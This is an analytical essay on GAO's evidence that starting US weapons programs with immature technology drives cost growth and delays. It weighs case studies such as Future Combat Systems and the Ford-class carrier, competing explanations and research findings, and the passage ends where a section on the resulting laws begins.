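The estimate ranges from about $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion, depending on the threshold and average used. None of these amounts is a forecast for the aircraft. Among 21 finished programs that GAO examined in 2006, development costs changed by anything from a 15.9 percent fall, for a training aircraft, to a 129.1 percent rise, for the V-22. On a $10 billion baseline, those changes would mean a final cost between $8.4 billion and $22.9 billion.

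Averages over a handful of programs can also hide large differences. In 2005 GAO named three programs that had entered development with mature technologies and had since held their design reviews. Unit costs had risen 8.2 percent for new engines and other upgrades to the C-5 transport aircraft and 7.1 percent for an air-launched missile, and had fallen 13.5 percent for the Tactical Tomahawk missile. The average is a rise of 0.6 percent, which is far from the result for any of the three.

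A single program can also change a small group's average substantially. Six programs of equal cost would average 2.6 percent cost growth if five met their estimates and the sixth overran by 15.6 percent. Adding a seventh program of the same cost that overran by 60 percent would raise the average to 10.8 percent. The estimated benefit of mature technology would then be about 8 percentage points smaller, even though its actual effect had not changed.

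In the foreword to the 2007 report, the head of GAO called the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable". He suggested that if the department wouldn't wait for more knowledge, it could at least raise its cost estimates to allow for what it didn't know. Later in the report, GAO wrote more cautiously that a gap in knowledge indicates "an increased risk—not a guarantee—of future problems".

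The more careful version fits the numbers better. Adding about a third to the development budget of every program started with immature technology might have given the department a reasonable total for the group, even with large errors for individual programs. But errors cancel out best across many programs of similar size, and two programs accounted for more than half of the money, so the total would still have depended heavily on those two.

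## How would immature technology lead to overruns, and when does an early start still pay?

An unproven component can hold up a whole weapons program even if it accounts for only a small part of the budget. GAO's explanation for overruns is mostly that a technical problem becomes much more expensive to solve once a large organization is waiting for the solution.

### From a failed test to an overrun

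Before a program starts, a small laboratory team usually works on the new technology. Failed tests are normal at this stage and cost fairly little, because few other people depend on the results. When product development begins, the contractor assembles a large engineering workforce to design the weapon and prepare to manufacture it. If the technology then fails a test, the contractor can't easily let these people go, since it will need them once the technology works. The department usually pays for them while they wait.

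Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer costs $250,000 a year. An extra year of work by a laboratory team of 50 then costs $12.5 million. A program with 2,000 engineers spends $500 million a year on them. Even if three-quarters of them find useful work during a one-year delay, paying the idle quarter costs $125 million, ten times as much as the laboratory team.

The solution may also force changes to the rest of the weapon. If a sensor turns out heavier than planned or needs more power, engineers may have to redo the structure and wiring around it. GAO described a similar risk in its report on the Army's Future Combat Systems. If the Army had to settle for weaker defenses against mines, its vehicles might need more armor, and the extra weight would make them harder to transport and supply.

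Meanwhile, parts that engineers have already chosen become obsolete. The F-22 fighter program began in 1986 with immature avionics, and more than 12 years later they were still causing delays and cost growth. In 1999 GAO expected almost 600 of the F-22's components to be obsolete by fiscal year 2000, while the aircraft was still in development. Someone has to find or design a replacement for each obsolete part the aircraft still needs.

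A technical delay can also lead to further delays that have nothing to do with the technology, because a longer program goes through more changes in leadership. According to Defense Department figures that GAO cited, an 11-year development program typically went through four program managers and seven secretaries of defense, and its costs grew by 30 percent. Each new manager or secretary could change the program's plans or funding.

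Program managers could limit the damage by stopping to finish the technology, but the budget process discourages this. In 1999 a program needed funding for the current year and a plan for the next six. A manager who asked for one more year to solve a technical problem might lose the money set aside for full development. It was often safer for the manager to stay on schedule and hope the technology would mature in time, even though any remaining problem would then appear at a more expensive stage.

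### The tenfold estimate

GAO cited industry experts who estimated that a problem costs about a tenth as much to fix before product development as it does afterward. They expected the cost to be higher still once manufacturing began. GAO didn't name the experts or describe any data behind the figure, and the true ratio must vary a lot between problems.

Even if the ratio is right, it applies only to problems that early tests can find. Laboratory work on the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle's engine, for example, could not have prevented the failures in the rest of the vehicle.

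Early tests cost money even when they find nothing wrong. Suppose a technology has a 30 percent chance of a hidden fault that would cost $100 million to fix late and $10 million to fix early. A test certain to find the fault saves $27 million on average, so it is worth buying for less than that. But GAO thought that bringing a technology to a high readiness level could reasonably cost $100 million or more. At $100 million, if the odds are the same and a late fix still costs ten times as much as an early one, the work would pay for itself only if the late fix cost more than about $370 million. Faults that expensive are plausible in a major weapon, especially if they stop other work, but probably not in every component.

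### Several technologies at once

The risk grows quickly when a weapon depends on several new technologies, because the program may have to wait for the slowest. If there are *n* technologies, each has a probability *p* of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, then:

probability that all are on time = *p*ⁿ

If a program needs five technologies, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At 70 percent each, it falls to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so a manager could be fairly confident about every technology and still expect the program to be late.

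In practice the delays are unlikely to be independent. The same contractor may be developing several of the technologies, or they may share a test site, so one setback can delay them together. This makes it more likely than the formula suggests that all will be on time. In the extreme case, all five are either on time or late together, and the probability for the group is the same as for a single technology. The table shows both cases, assuming that a late technology always holds the program up by one year:

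| | 90% chance each | 70% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| All five on time, independent delays | 59% | 17% |
| All five on time, delays always shared | 90% | 70% |
| Average program delay, independent delays | 4.9 months | 10.0 months |
| Average program delay, delays always shared | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |

Other kinds of dependence make delays worse. If a manager moves engineers from one technology to rescue another, the first may fall behind. If a radar can't be tested until its new power supply works, and each is a year late, the program loses two years instead of one.

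A proven substitute helps because the program no longer has to wait for the new technology. If two of the five technologies have substitutes, only the other three have to be on time, and the probability rises from 59 to 73 percent in the first case and from 17 to 34 percent in the second. When the Virginia-class submarine's rubber-based torpedo ejection system failed, the Navy could use the older one.

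### Why programs start early anyway

The Defense Department's science organizations usually considered their job done at around TRL 5, when a technology looked feasible, and limited money was much of the reason they stopped there. When GAO looked at the department's budget in 1999, these organizations received about $8 billion a year, roughly a fifth of all its research and development funding, and spread it over several thousand projects. A single project that needed $100 million to go further would have taken money from many others.

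Weapons programs, which were far fewer, shared the remaining $30 billion or so. The F-22 alone sometimes received more than $2 billion in a year. A technology stuck at TRL 5 was therefore much more likely to get the money it needed to mature if it joined a program, even though GAO warned against joining one that early.

In 1992 the Air Force began the Airborne Laser as a technology project. It planned to spend eight years building and testing a demonstrator, so that the laser and its beam control system would reach TRL 6 or 7 before any weapons program started. But the project was expected to cost $800 million, with some years approaching $200 million, and the weapon's intended users seemed uninterested. In 1996, four years into the plan, the Air Force turned the project into a weapons program. The project's former manager told GAO that this was necessary to make it look real to the users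 and not like "a scientific curiosity".

The Air Force got the support and funding it wanted, but the program now had to meet all the users' requirements. According to the former manager, the program paid less attention to the basic technical hurdles. It also needed more expensive demonstrations, which didn't necessarily prove more about the laser.

Competition for funds also rewards ambitious promises. The Air Force justified the F-22 as faster, stealthier and more lethal than its existing fighters, and the aircraft needed the immature avionics to set it apart. A more modest aircraft would have been easier to build, but its funding would have been harder to justify. Commercial firms have a reason to avoid overpromising because customers may refuse to buy a product that is late or disappointing, whereas the military rarely abandons a program for those reasons.

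GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) said that the department still has to secure long-term funding before it fully understands a program. Officials also have an incentive to commit money quickly so that another program doesn't get it. An early start can therefore make sense for a program office even when it is bad for the department as a whole.

### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was an extreme case of starting with many new technologies at once. The Army wanted vehicles light enough to move quickly by air. They would survive by finding and hitting the enemy first instead of relying on heavy armor. They therefore depended on the sensors, weapons and information network around them, and if the network failed, soldiers could be left in lightly protected vehicles without warning of an attack.

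The program entered development in May 2003. GAO found that none of its 49 critical technologies had by then reached the level of maturity that department policy recommended. Army leaders had started early partly to change the Army's culture, and they thought the risks were manageable.

GAO told Congress that, almost two years after the program started, the Army had invested $4.6 billion and only one of more than 50 technologies was mature. By March 2006, 18 of 49 technologies had reached TRL 6 and none had reached TRL 7, according to the assessment GAO used. Army officials said none might reach TRL 7 until the production decision planned for fiscal year 2012. The Army was also still working out what each vehicle and sensor had to do. It had agreed on about 11,500 requirements for the system as a whole and expected roughly 90,000 more for its 18 parts.

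The formula for several technologies suggests how ambitious this was. If each of 49 independent technologies had a 95 percent chance of being on time, there would be an 8 percent chance that all of them were. The Army also depended on 52 separate programs, including a new military radio that was in serious trouble. Even if each of the 101 technologies and programs had a 99 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all were would be 36 percent. The 95 and 99 percent figures are invented, and the Army could have dropped or replaced some items, but almost any plan that depended on so many items would be easily delayed.

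The first cost estimate was $92 billion, according to Government Executive's *GAO finds poor management puts Army program at risk* (2006). By March 2006 GAO put the cost at $160.7 billion, an increase of 76 percent, and development was due to take four years longer. Immature technology was not the only reason, since in 2004 the Army had restored four systems it had earlier left unfunded. Both estimates also included expected inflation, so a longer schedule alone would have raised the total.

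The Army disputed GAO's criticism. An Army general named Thompson said that 35 of the 44 key technologies at the time had reached TRL 6, according to DefenceTalk. He put the overrun at about 6.5 percent of a $159 billion program and blamed it on restructuring, larger quantities and inflation, among other things. His percentage must have used a later baseline than the original $92 billion. But the readiness figures suggest that the technologies were maturing, several years after the Army had committed to them.

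The department canceled the program in 2009, though the Army continued work on some of its parts. The program therefore has no final cost or delay to compare with the plan. The 76 percent cost increase and four-year delay are only forecasts made a third of the way through development, when the Army had already spent $4.7 billion.

### The Ford-class carrier

The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford (CVN 78) had a narrower problem. Before construction began, GAO identified three troubled systems: an electromagnetic aircraft launcher, a new arresting gear for stopping planes as they land, and a dual band radar. According to a later GAO report, the agency warned in 2007 that the Navy had underestimated the ship's cost and that critical technologies were immature.

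A shipyard needs large equipment by a certain date because workers build the rest of the ship around it. If a launcher is late, the Navy can delay the ship or install equipment it hasn't finished testing. GAO (2013) found that the Navy had chosen to produce some systems before showing that they were mature, to meet the installation dates. This protected the construction schedule in the short run, but any fault found later would be in equipment already installed in a nearly finished ship.

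The Navy then postponed some of the work until after delivery. GAO warned that the planned March 2016 delivery and the $12.9 billion estimate depended on deferring this work and its costs. Further cost growth seemed likely. According to The Maritime Executive's *The Third Ford-Class Carrier Will Be Delayed for Years* (2025), the ship cost $2.8 billion more to build than planned and was still incomplete when it entered service in 2017, though the original plan was to deliver it in 2015.

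The delay was about two years on paper, but it looks much worse when measured by the end of initial operational testing. In July 2026, GAO reported that this testing would not finish until February 2028, more than ten years after delivery. UPI (2020) reported that GAO considered the ship's critical technologies mature by June 2020, while the Navy was still struggling to show that the launcher, arresting gear and radar were reliable. A high readiness level is evidence that a technology works, but it doesn't guarantee reliability.

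The problems also spread to the next ship, CVN 79, which the Navy started building before it had finished learning from the first. The cost of CVN 79 has risen by more than $1.5 billion since 2021. Program officials told GAO that they had changed the design during construction partly because of immature technologies. In the past year the Navy postponed the ship's delivery by almost two years, to March 2027, and officials blamed continuing trouble with an elevator and a landing subsystem.

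Still, the Navy has had some use from its early start. The Ford completed a full deployment and began a second in June 2025, before its operational tests ended. If the Navy had held off construction until all three systems were reliable, it would probably have had to wait many years or build another carrier of an older design. Future Combat Systems produced no comparable benefit, since the Army never fielded the network of vehicles it had planned.

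### When starting early is faster

An early start saves the time that the technology would have needed to mature first, but it also tends to make development slip further. The comparison between the two programs suggests that a program that starts early delivers sooner only if the time saved is longer than the extra slip.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose development should take ten years, or 120 months. It slips by 40 percent if the program starts with immature technology and by 10 percent if the technology is mature:

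- Starting early, development takes 120 × 1.40 = 168 months.
- Starting after the technology matures, it takes 120 × 1.10 = 132 months, plus the time spent waiting.

The extra delay from starting early is three years. If maturing the technology first would take two years, waiting is faster. If it would take five, starting early delivers the weapon two years sooner.

Cost adds another condition. Suppose development should cost $10 billion and overruns by 30 percent after an early start, roughly in line with GAO's averages from 2005 to 2007. After a mature start it overruns by 5 percent, and maturing the technology costs another $0.5 billion. The early start then costs $13 billion and the mature start $11 billion. The department pays $2 billion extra, whether or not it gets the weapon sooner:

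| Time needed to mature the technology first | Delivery with an early start | Extra cost per month gained |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months later | No months gained |
| 36 months | At the same time | No months gained |
| 48 months | 12 months sooner | $167 million |
| 60 months | 24 months sooner | $83 million |
| 120 months | 84 months sooner | $24 million |

An early start makes sense only if having the weapon for another month is worth more than the figure in the last column. During a war, that extra month might save lives, and even in peacetime a delay can be expensive. GAO says that late deliveries of the KC-46 tanker aircraft forced the department to spend heavily to keep its much older tankers in service. But if the existing equipment works well and no enemy is catching up, a few extra months may be worth very little.

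The last row of the table matters because long waits do happen. Ford and Hughes each waited about ten years. With the assumed slips, a military program that waited that long would deliver its weapon seven years later than one that started immediately. GAO's advice could therefore delay some weapons that the military needs soon.

But the slip would probably be larger than 40 percent for such a difficult technology. If the technology needs ten years of laboratory work, putting it into a weapons program is unlikely to make it ready much faster. By 1999 Comanche's schedule had slipped by 120 percent. In the example, a slip that large would raise the break-even point from 36 months to 132, longer than Ford or Hughes waited.

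By contrast, GAO's averages suggest that an early start would often be faster for a technology that needed several more years to mature. In its 2007 report, programs that started with immature technology slipped about 20 months more than those that started with mature technology, so an early start would save time if maturing the technology first took longer than that. However, many of the programs were unfinished, so the gap could still have widened. Whether an early start is faster depends heavily on how long the slip will be, which is hard to know when the technology is new.

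The example also assumes that the technology eventually works. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it never does, and that the department would discover this after spending $0.5 billion in the laboratory but only after spending $4 billion in a program. The early start then adds another $0.7 billion to the expected cost. The delivery date also needs adjusting, because a month with an unreliable weapon is worth less than a month with one that works.

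Sometimes the Defense Department can go ahead with part of a weapon and leave the immature technology for a later version. GAO reported that the Navy split its program for a new lightweight torpedo, the MK 54 MOD 2, into two versions in August 2025. The new propulsion system had matured more slowly than planned, which was one reason the program was more than five years late. The first version will use the current torpedo's propulsion system and focus on making the weapon more lethal, and the second will add the new propulsion system.

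The Navy now expects the first version to provide a limited capability by early 2031, whereas the old plan called for an initial capability in March 2033. The torpedo will be less capable than the Navy had promised, and parts shortages could still delay it, but its delivery no longer depends on the new propulsion system.

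## Is immature technology the cause, or only a sign of ambitious programs?

In GAO's comparisons from 2005 to 2007, development costs grew about 30 percentage points more in programs that started with immature technology. The same gap could appear even if immature technology did no harm, if those programs would have had higher cost growth anyway. Waiting for the technology to mature would then save much less than GAO's averages suggest.

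### Harder weapons

Ambition is the most obvious rival explanation. An aircraft that has to outperform all earlier ones needs new technology, and it is also harder to design and test, even after each new component works. Statisticians call a factor like this a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the result.

A simple formula gives the size of the gap that ambition could produce alone:

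gap = (extra cost growth in hard programs) × (share of immature starts that are hard − share of mature starts that are hard)

Suppose hard programs overrun by 40 percent and easy ones by 10 percent, whatever the state of their technology. If 80 percent of programs started with immature technology are hard, compared with only 20 percent of those started with mature technology, the two groups average overruns of 34 and 16 percent. Difficulty alone then produces an 18-point gap. For it to produce all 30 points with the same mix of programs, hard programs would have to overrun by 50 points more than easy ones.

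These numbers are invented, but GAO's two groups do seem to have differed in this way. The programs it named in 2005 as having started with mature technology were two missiles and a set of upgrades, including new engines, for an existing transport aircraft. Those that started with immature technology included the Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems.

*System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) gives broader evidence from 151 yearly observations of 48 programs. It reports statistically significant links between whether GAO rated a program's technology as mature and several other features, including the program's research budget, whether it was a joint program and whether its requirements were unstable. Any of these could affect costs directly. But GAO made the ratings in the middle of development, so they are only indirect evidence about how programs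 differed at the start.

GAO's best reply is that officials choose how ambitious a program is. They can relax a requirement when the technology isn't ready, as the Comanche program's manager asked them to do. On this view, the demanding requirement and the immature technology are parts of one bad decision, so it makes little sense to blame only one of them.

This is a good answer to who is responsible for an overrun, but a program that avoids one by asking for less also delivers less. If the military needs the full capability, the useful comparison is between starting the same weapon early and starting it late, whereas GAO's averages compare different weapons. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle was ambitious and overran badly, even though its technology was mostly mature. Ambition could plausibly explain half or more of the gap between GAO's averages, but probably not all of it, because the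 programs that started with immature technology are unlikely to be exactly the hard ones.

### Low first estimates

Another explanation is that first estimates are usually too low. Costs in completed programs from a 30-year period grew by an average of 46 percent over the Milestone B estimate, according to a RAND Corporation research summary that DefenceTalk reprinted.

McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, tried to separate low estimates from other causes of cost growth. McNicol works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that advises the Defense Department. He measured unit costs from Milestone B through the end of purchasing, adjusted for changes in the number of units bought.

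Unit costs grew by an average of 37 percent in 45 programs that passed Milestone B between fiscal years 1987 and 2002, when defense budgets were tight. Using a Defense Department database on the causes of cost growth, McNicol divided the total roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Decisions to buy more or less capability than planned | 12 |
| Unrealistic baselines | 21 |
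| Management lapses and outside events | 4 at most |

His explanation is that sponsors compete harder for money when budgets are tight, which gives them more reason to promise a low price. Most of the growth came in programs that lasted into a period of larger budgets. These programs may have used the new money for capability they had promised but never funded. Some may also have started with modest plans and expanded them.

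Planners could catch some low estimates without assessing the technology. In *Extreme Cost Growth*, Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015) studied six Air Force programs and concluded that the cost of earlier, similar weapons was a strong guide to the cost of new ones. They advised planners to be skeptical of claims that a new technology would make a weapon much cheaper than its predecessor.

But low estimates explain overall cost growth better than they explain the gap GAO found between programs that started with mature technology and those that didn't. If every estimate were too low by the same proportion, both groups would overrun by the same percentage. Low estimates produce a gap only if the programs with immature technology have the more optimistic ones. That is plausible, because an estimate is hard to disprove when nobody has built the thing. But then immature technology is part of the reason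 the estimate is low.

The distinction affects how much the department would save by waiting for technology to mature. Suppose an aircraft will cost $13 billion to develop whenever the program starts. If officials estimate $10 billion, the program overruns by 30 percent, but an accurate estimate would remove the overrun without saving any money. McNicol thinks much of the cost growth from unrealistic baselines is late recognition of costs that were always there. Late recognition still does some damage, because the department has to disrupt other programs to find the money.

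McNicol also found evidence that supports GAO. In 1969 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, introduced a policy called "fly before you buy", which added a phase for maturing critical technologies before full development. After allowing for budgets and program length, McNicol found that Packard's reforms were associated with significantly lower cost growth. Average cost growth fell from about 74 percent to 37 percent, mainly because far fewer programs had extreme overruns.

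Packard's reforms come closest to testing GAO's advice across a whole portfolio of weapons, but they combined several changes. Packard also ended the use of contracts that fixed the price of both development and production in advance. McNicol thinks this change alone accounts for a substantial part of the improvement. If it accounted for half, about 18 points of the improvement would remain for the new phase and for stricter reviews, which he also credits.

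### Decisions made after the start

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* attributes more than two-thirds of the cost growth in 35 programs to government decisions, mostly about quantities, requirements or schedules, and less than a third to everything else, including estimating errors. McNicol attributes a much smaller share, about a third, to program changes, partly because he had already removed the effect of quantity.

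Buying more weapons raises a program's total cost even when nothing has gone wrong, but this only slightly weakens GAO's comparison, because the number of aircraft the department buys has little effect on the cost of developing them. In its 2020 assessment, GAO also found that the costs of major programs had grown by $628 billion, or 54 percent, since their first estimates, and that most of this growth was unrelated to larger quantities.

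Changes to requirements and schedules are harder to interpret. If a sensor fails a test and an official extends the schedule by a year, the extension is a government decision, but the sensor's failure caused it. RAND's categories therefore can't rule out immature technology as an underlying cause. Some decisions have causes unrelated to immature technology, such as a new threat or a budget cut, and those would have raised costs in either group.

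### Eight programs that GAO followed for years

The most direct challenge to technology readiness levels (TRLs) is McKeon's *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems* (2012). McKeon, a professor at the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, concluded that TRLs are "not a good indicator of program performance". Six of the eight programs he reviewed had reported that all their technologies were mature, and he says all six later had significant delays and overruns.

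McKeon took his data from GAO's annual assessments from 2003 to 2011. For each program he noted how many critical technologies GAO listed as mature each year, then calculated how much unit costs had risen, after inflation, since all of them were mature:

| Program | Mature technologies in 2004 | Year from which McKeon counts | Unit cost growth to 2011 | Growth in procurement cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
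| Excalibur artillery shell | 0 of 3 | 2006 | 224% | 136% |
| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | 4 of 5 | 2005 | 122% | 106% |
| C-5 transport upgrade | 1 of 1 | 2004 | 52% | 38% |
| SBIRS High missile-warning satellites | 3 of 3 | 2004 | 35% | 167% |
| Reaper drone | 3 of 4 | 2008 | 0% | 17% |
| Global Hawk drone | 4 of 14 | 2007 | −2% | 13% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 0 of 8 | Never fully mature | – | – |
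| Joint Tactical Radio System | 0 of 20 | Never fully mature | – | – |

McKeon's numbers only partly support his claim. Reaper and Global Hawk had essentially no growth in unit cost after their technologies matured, so only four of the six programs had large cost overruns. Cuts in quantity also inflated some of the increases. For example, the Marine Corps reduced its order for the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle by 42 percent in 2008. McKeon picked the programs for variety, interviewed nobody in the program offices and ran no statistical test.

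McKeon also tested a different claim from GAO's. GAO says technology should be mature when development starts, while he counted from whenever it became mature. Excalibur began in 1997 and had no mature technologies in 2004, so GAO would call it an immature start and would have predicted its later overruns.

The C-5 is a better test because GAO had classed it as a mature start. Its one critical technology was an engine already on the commercial market. In 2005 GAO put the C-5's unit cost growth at 8.2 percent, and by McKeon's calculation unit costs rose by another 52 percent between 2004 and 2011. If GAO had used 52 percent for the C-5, the average cost growth for the three mature starts it named in 2005 would have been about 15 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

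Much of the increase in the C-5's unit cost came from a smaller order. The planned number of aircraft fell from 111 to 52, while the cost of each, including development, rose from $87 million to $137 million. The total implied by these figures fell from $9.7 billion to $7.1 billion. Although the engine was mature, the department was paying about three-quarters of the original total for less than half of the aircraft.

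The satellites' flight software, which GAO's list of technologies seems to have missed, failed unexpectedly during testing in 2007. The department expected the redesign to add about $414 million and delay the first launch by at least 15 months. McKeon counted only three sentences about software in GAO's 2003 to 2007 write-ups of the program.

His study therefore does little to show that starting a program with immature technology is harmless. It is better evidence that mature technology doesn't protect a program from later problems in software or integration.

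### Who rates the technology

McKeon's table also raises doubts about the ratings. The Joint Tactical Radio System had 19 mature technologies out of 20 in 2009, but 12 a year later. A successful demonstration can't be undone, so either the 2009 rating was too generous or design changes had made the old tests irrelevant. Global Hawk went from 6 mature technologies out of 13 in 2006 to 10 out of 10 in 2007, so its list had shrunk by three.

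Random mistakes of this kind make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If the true gap is 30 points and 3 of the 10 programs in the mature group belong in the immature group, the mature group's average rises by 9 points and the measured gap shrinks to 21.

Hindsight has the opposite effect and can make immature technology look more harmful than it is. Suppose 10 programs start with mature technology and 20 with immature technology, and maturity has no effect. In each group, half the programs overrun their estimates by 50 percent and the rest meet them, so both groups average 25 percent. Now suppose the managers of two troubled mature programs later decide that their technology can't have been ready. Reclassifying those two programs as immature lowers the mature group's average to about 19 percent and raises the other group's to 27, which creates a gap of more than 8 points even though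 maturity has no effect.

The argument for TRLs is that they describe tests. Whether a prototype flew leaves less room for opinion than whether a technology is "moderate risk", the label the Army had given Comanche's sensor. The department also came to use independent panels to review TRL ratings. But Kamp and Malalla cite research by Bailey and colleagues, who described even the formal assessments as qualitative and subjective. Bailey's group found that the engineering work behind an assessment predicted how a program would perform, but the assessment itself did not.

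Rating errors could plausibly have moved GAO's gap by about 10 points in either direction. This is a better reason to doubt the gap's exact size than to think there is no gap.

### A few very large programs

A few weapons programs can account for most of the total cost growth. Leonard and Wallace (2014) made this point about the Air Force in *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth Is Driven by Three Space Programs and the F-35A*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, those four programs accounted for 95 percent of the cost growth in the service's continuing programs. One of the four was the missile-warning satellite program that McKeon studied.

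GAO's gap in development costs doesn't depend on such programs, since it was even wider in 2007, when every program counted equally. The small number of programs that started with mature technology is a more serious weakness.

### Studies with larger samples

Independent researchers have used GAO's data to look for the same pattern across more programs. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) presented early results for 32 weapons at a conference, in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*. They started with 128 programs from GAO's reports, removed ships and programs with too little data, and randomly chose eight programs from each service and eight joint programs from the remaining 54.

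Weapons programs that started with less mature technology tended to have more delays and more growth in unit cost by the time of the design review. The weapons were grouped by maturity, so the very close fit of the curves relating maturity to delays and cost growth probably reflects group averages and hides large differences between individual programs.

Later research did not support the finding on cost. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* that following GAO's guidance on technology maturity affected schedules but not costs. Following its guidance on design maturity, which is measured by the share of drawings ready for release, was linked to improvements in both. Katz's dissertation of the same title found little evidence that the Defense Department's own, less demanding guidance on maturity had any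 effect.

This is a serious problem for GAO's cost argument, which depends on delays being expensive. Technology may affect cost through design. Engineers can't finish the drawings around a sensor whose size and weight keep changing, so the data may attribute part of the cost of an immature sensor to an immature design. Katz and his colleagues also looked only at costs during the development phase, and some of the added cost may come in production. Neither possibility justifies attributing the full 30-point gap to immature technology, since GAO found that gap in development costs.

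Copeland, Holzer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems*, offer some support for the link through design. They compared 70 programs that had demonstrated a prototype before full development with 47 that had not:

| | With a demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings released by the critical design review | 73.7% | 51.25% |
| Schedule slip to that review | 1.84% | 12.45% |
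| Cost growth, 2006 to 2011 | 7.82% | 17.58% |
| Time from program start to initial capability | 9.08 years | 10.95 years |

However, both groups had about the same cost growth since the first full estimate, and about the same percentage growth in time to initial capability. Copeland and colleagues still wrote that demonstrations have a "profound positive influence" on results. Their figures support this for progress up to the design review, but not for cost growth over the life of a program, which is the measure GAO used.

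Some programs may be in the wrong group. Copeland and colleagues often inferred that a program had held a demonstration because it had gone through a formal technology assessment or an early demonstration phase. They also defined the group without demonstrations as programs that began at or after the start of full development, but by their averages, programs in that group began almost two years before full development. Either the averages cover different programs or some programs were misclassified.

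They also found that costs had grown by 26.2 percent in programs that entered development before July 2001, when the department adopted TRLs, and by 3.64 percent in later ones. However, the later programs had much less time to overrun, because the data end in 2011.

One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that ambition explains everything. Among programs with demonstrations, those with more critical technologies tended to spend longer maturing them, and those that spent longer tended to have less cost growth. The correlation between time spent and cost growth was strong, at −0.71, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. If new technology were only a sign of a difficult program, a long technology phase would probably go with larger overruns. But the significance levels suggest that some of these correlations cover only about a dozen programs, so they are limited evidence.

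Across these studies, the evidence that immature technology causes delays is stronger than the evidence that it raises costs. Katz and his colleagues found a link to delays both times, and Copeland and colleagues found that the design review slipped much less in programs with demonstrations. Immature technology likely still raises costs somewhat, because programs keep paying engineers while they wait, but the effect is probably well below 30 points after accounting for ambition and low estimates.

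### What would identify a causal effect

A better study would need many more mature starts. Suppose cost growth varies between programs with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, as in the earlier example. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 30 points at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need this many programs in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 50² ÷ 30² ≈ 44

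GAO had far fewer than 44 programs that started with mature technology. Even 44 would only help to rule out chance, because if those programs were also easier, a larger sample would have the same bias. Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues have called for analysis that considers technology maturity, design maturity, program length and complexity together. This would help, but it could adjust only for differences that someone has measured.

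Researchers could control for ambition more directly by comparing programs just above and just below a readiness threshold. These programs should be about equally ambitious, so a large difference in their results would suggest that immature technology was the cause. TRLs are too coarse for this comparison because they move in whole steps, and one step can represent years of work. Researchers would need the test records behind the ratings. They would also have to check whether officials had raised any ratings just past the threshold to get programs approved.

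Researchers could also compare any programs that Congress postponed for reasons unrelated to technology with similar programs that started on time. The delay would give the components more time to mature while the weapons stayed just as ambitious. But budget cuts are a poor source of such delays, because McNicol found that tight budgets also affect how realistic the first estimates are.

The most practical option may be to compare technologies within a single program, which all share the same leadership, budget and overall ambition. Comanche's engine and rotor, which gave less trouble than its less mature sensor and avionics, suggest what such a comparison might find. A larger study should be possible, since Copeland and colleagues counted 485 critical technologies in 112 programs. With planned and actual completion dates for each, a researcher could estimate:

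slip = program effect + type effect + *b* × TRL at program start + error

The program effect accounts for anything that delays a whole program, such as a budget cut. The type effect accounts for differences between kinds of technology; engines, for example, may be easier to finish than avionics. The coefficient *b* then measures how much the slip changes with each extra level of readiness, and it should be negative if GAO's argument is right.

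Even this would miss the cost of keeping the rest of the program waiting for a late component. To measure that cost, researchers would have to trace how one component's delay spread, using records of who was waiting for what.

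## Which laws and rules followed?

Congress and the Defense Department acted before researchers had settled whether immature technology causes overruns. By 2006, a major program could enter full development only after a senior official certified that its technology worked in a relevant environment or formally waived the requirement. Congress replaced that certification in December 2024. An official must now consider whether the technology has been shown to work in such an environment, but can probably approve the program even if it hasn't.

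### The department's policy and the first reports to Congress

The Department of Defense formally endorsed TRLs in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). The department's acquisition instruction already required developers to demonstrate a technology in a relevant environment, or preferably an operational one, before a program could use it in product development. If the technology fell short, the program had to use a mature alternative that met the users' needs. The rule did not help with a weapon like BAT, whose acoustic sensor had no alternative.

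The Senate wanted to make the demonstration a legal requirement, but the House had no similar provision. The two chambers compromised on a reporting requirement in the fiscal 2002 defense authorization act, one of the annual laws that set defense policy. Wifcon, a website that reprints contracting legislation, has the text under the title *Reports on Maturity of Technology at Initiation of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. Each year from 2003 to 2006, the secretary of defense had to tell the armed services committees which major programs had entered full development with immature key technology in the previous year, and justify each case. The reports also had to list any maturity rating that the department's deputy undersecretary for science and technology disagreed with.

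Congress soon closed two gaps. The department could avoid a disagreement over a rating by not ordering an independent assessment. The fiscal 2003 act therefore required it to explain any decision not to order one, as Wifcon's *Independent technology readiness assessments* shows. The reporting duty also referred to the version of the department's instruction in force when the 2002 act passed, which the department replaced in May 2003. According to Wifcon's *Applicability of Requirement for Reports on Maturity of Technology*, the fiscal 2004 act extended the duty to any successor instruction.

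In November 2003 GAO praised the new policy but said the policy lacked controls, meaning measurable criteria that officials must consider before a program advances. For example, the policy suggested counting completed drawings to judge a design but set no minimum percentage. The department agreed to record and justify its decisions to move programs forward, but not to report them to anyone outside the department. The policy also left out space and missile defense programs, which had separate guidance and received about 35 percent of the department's development funds that year.

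### The certification

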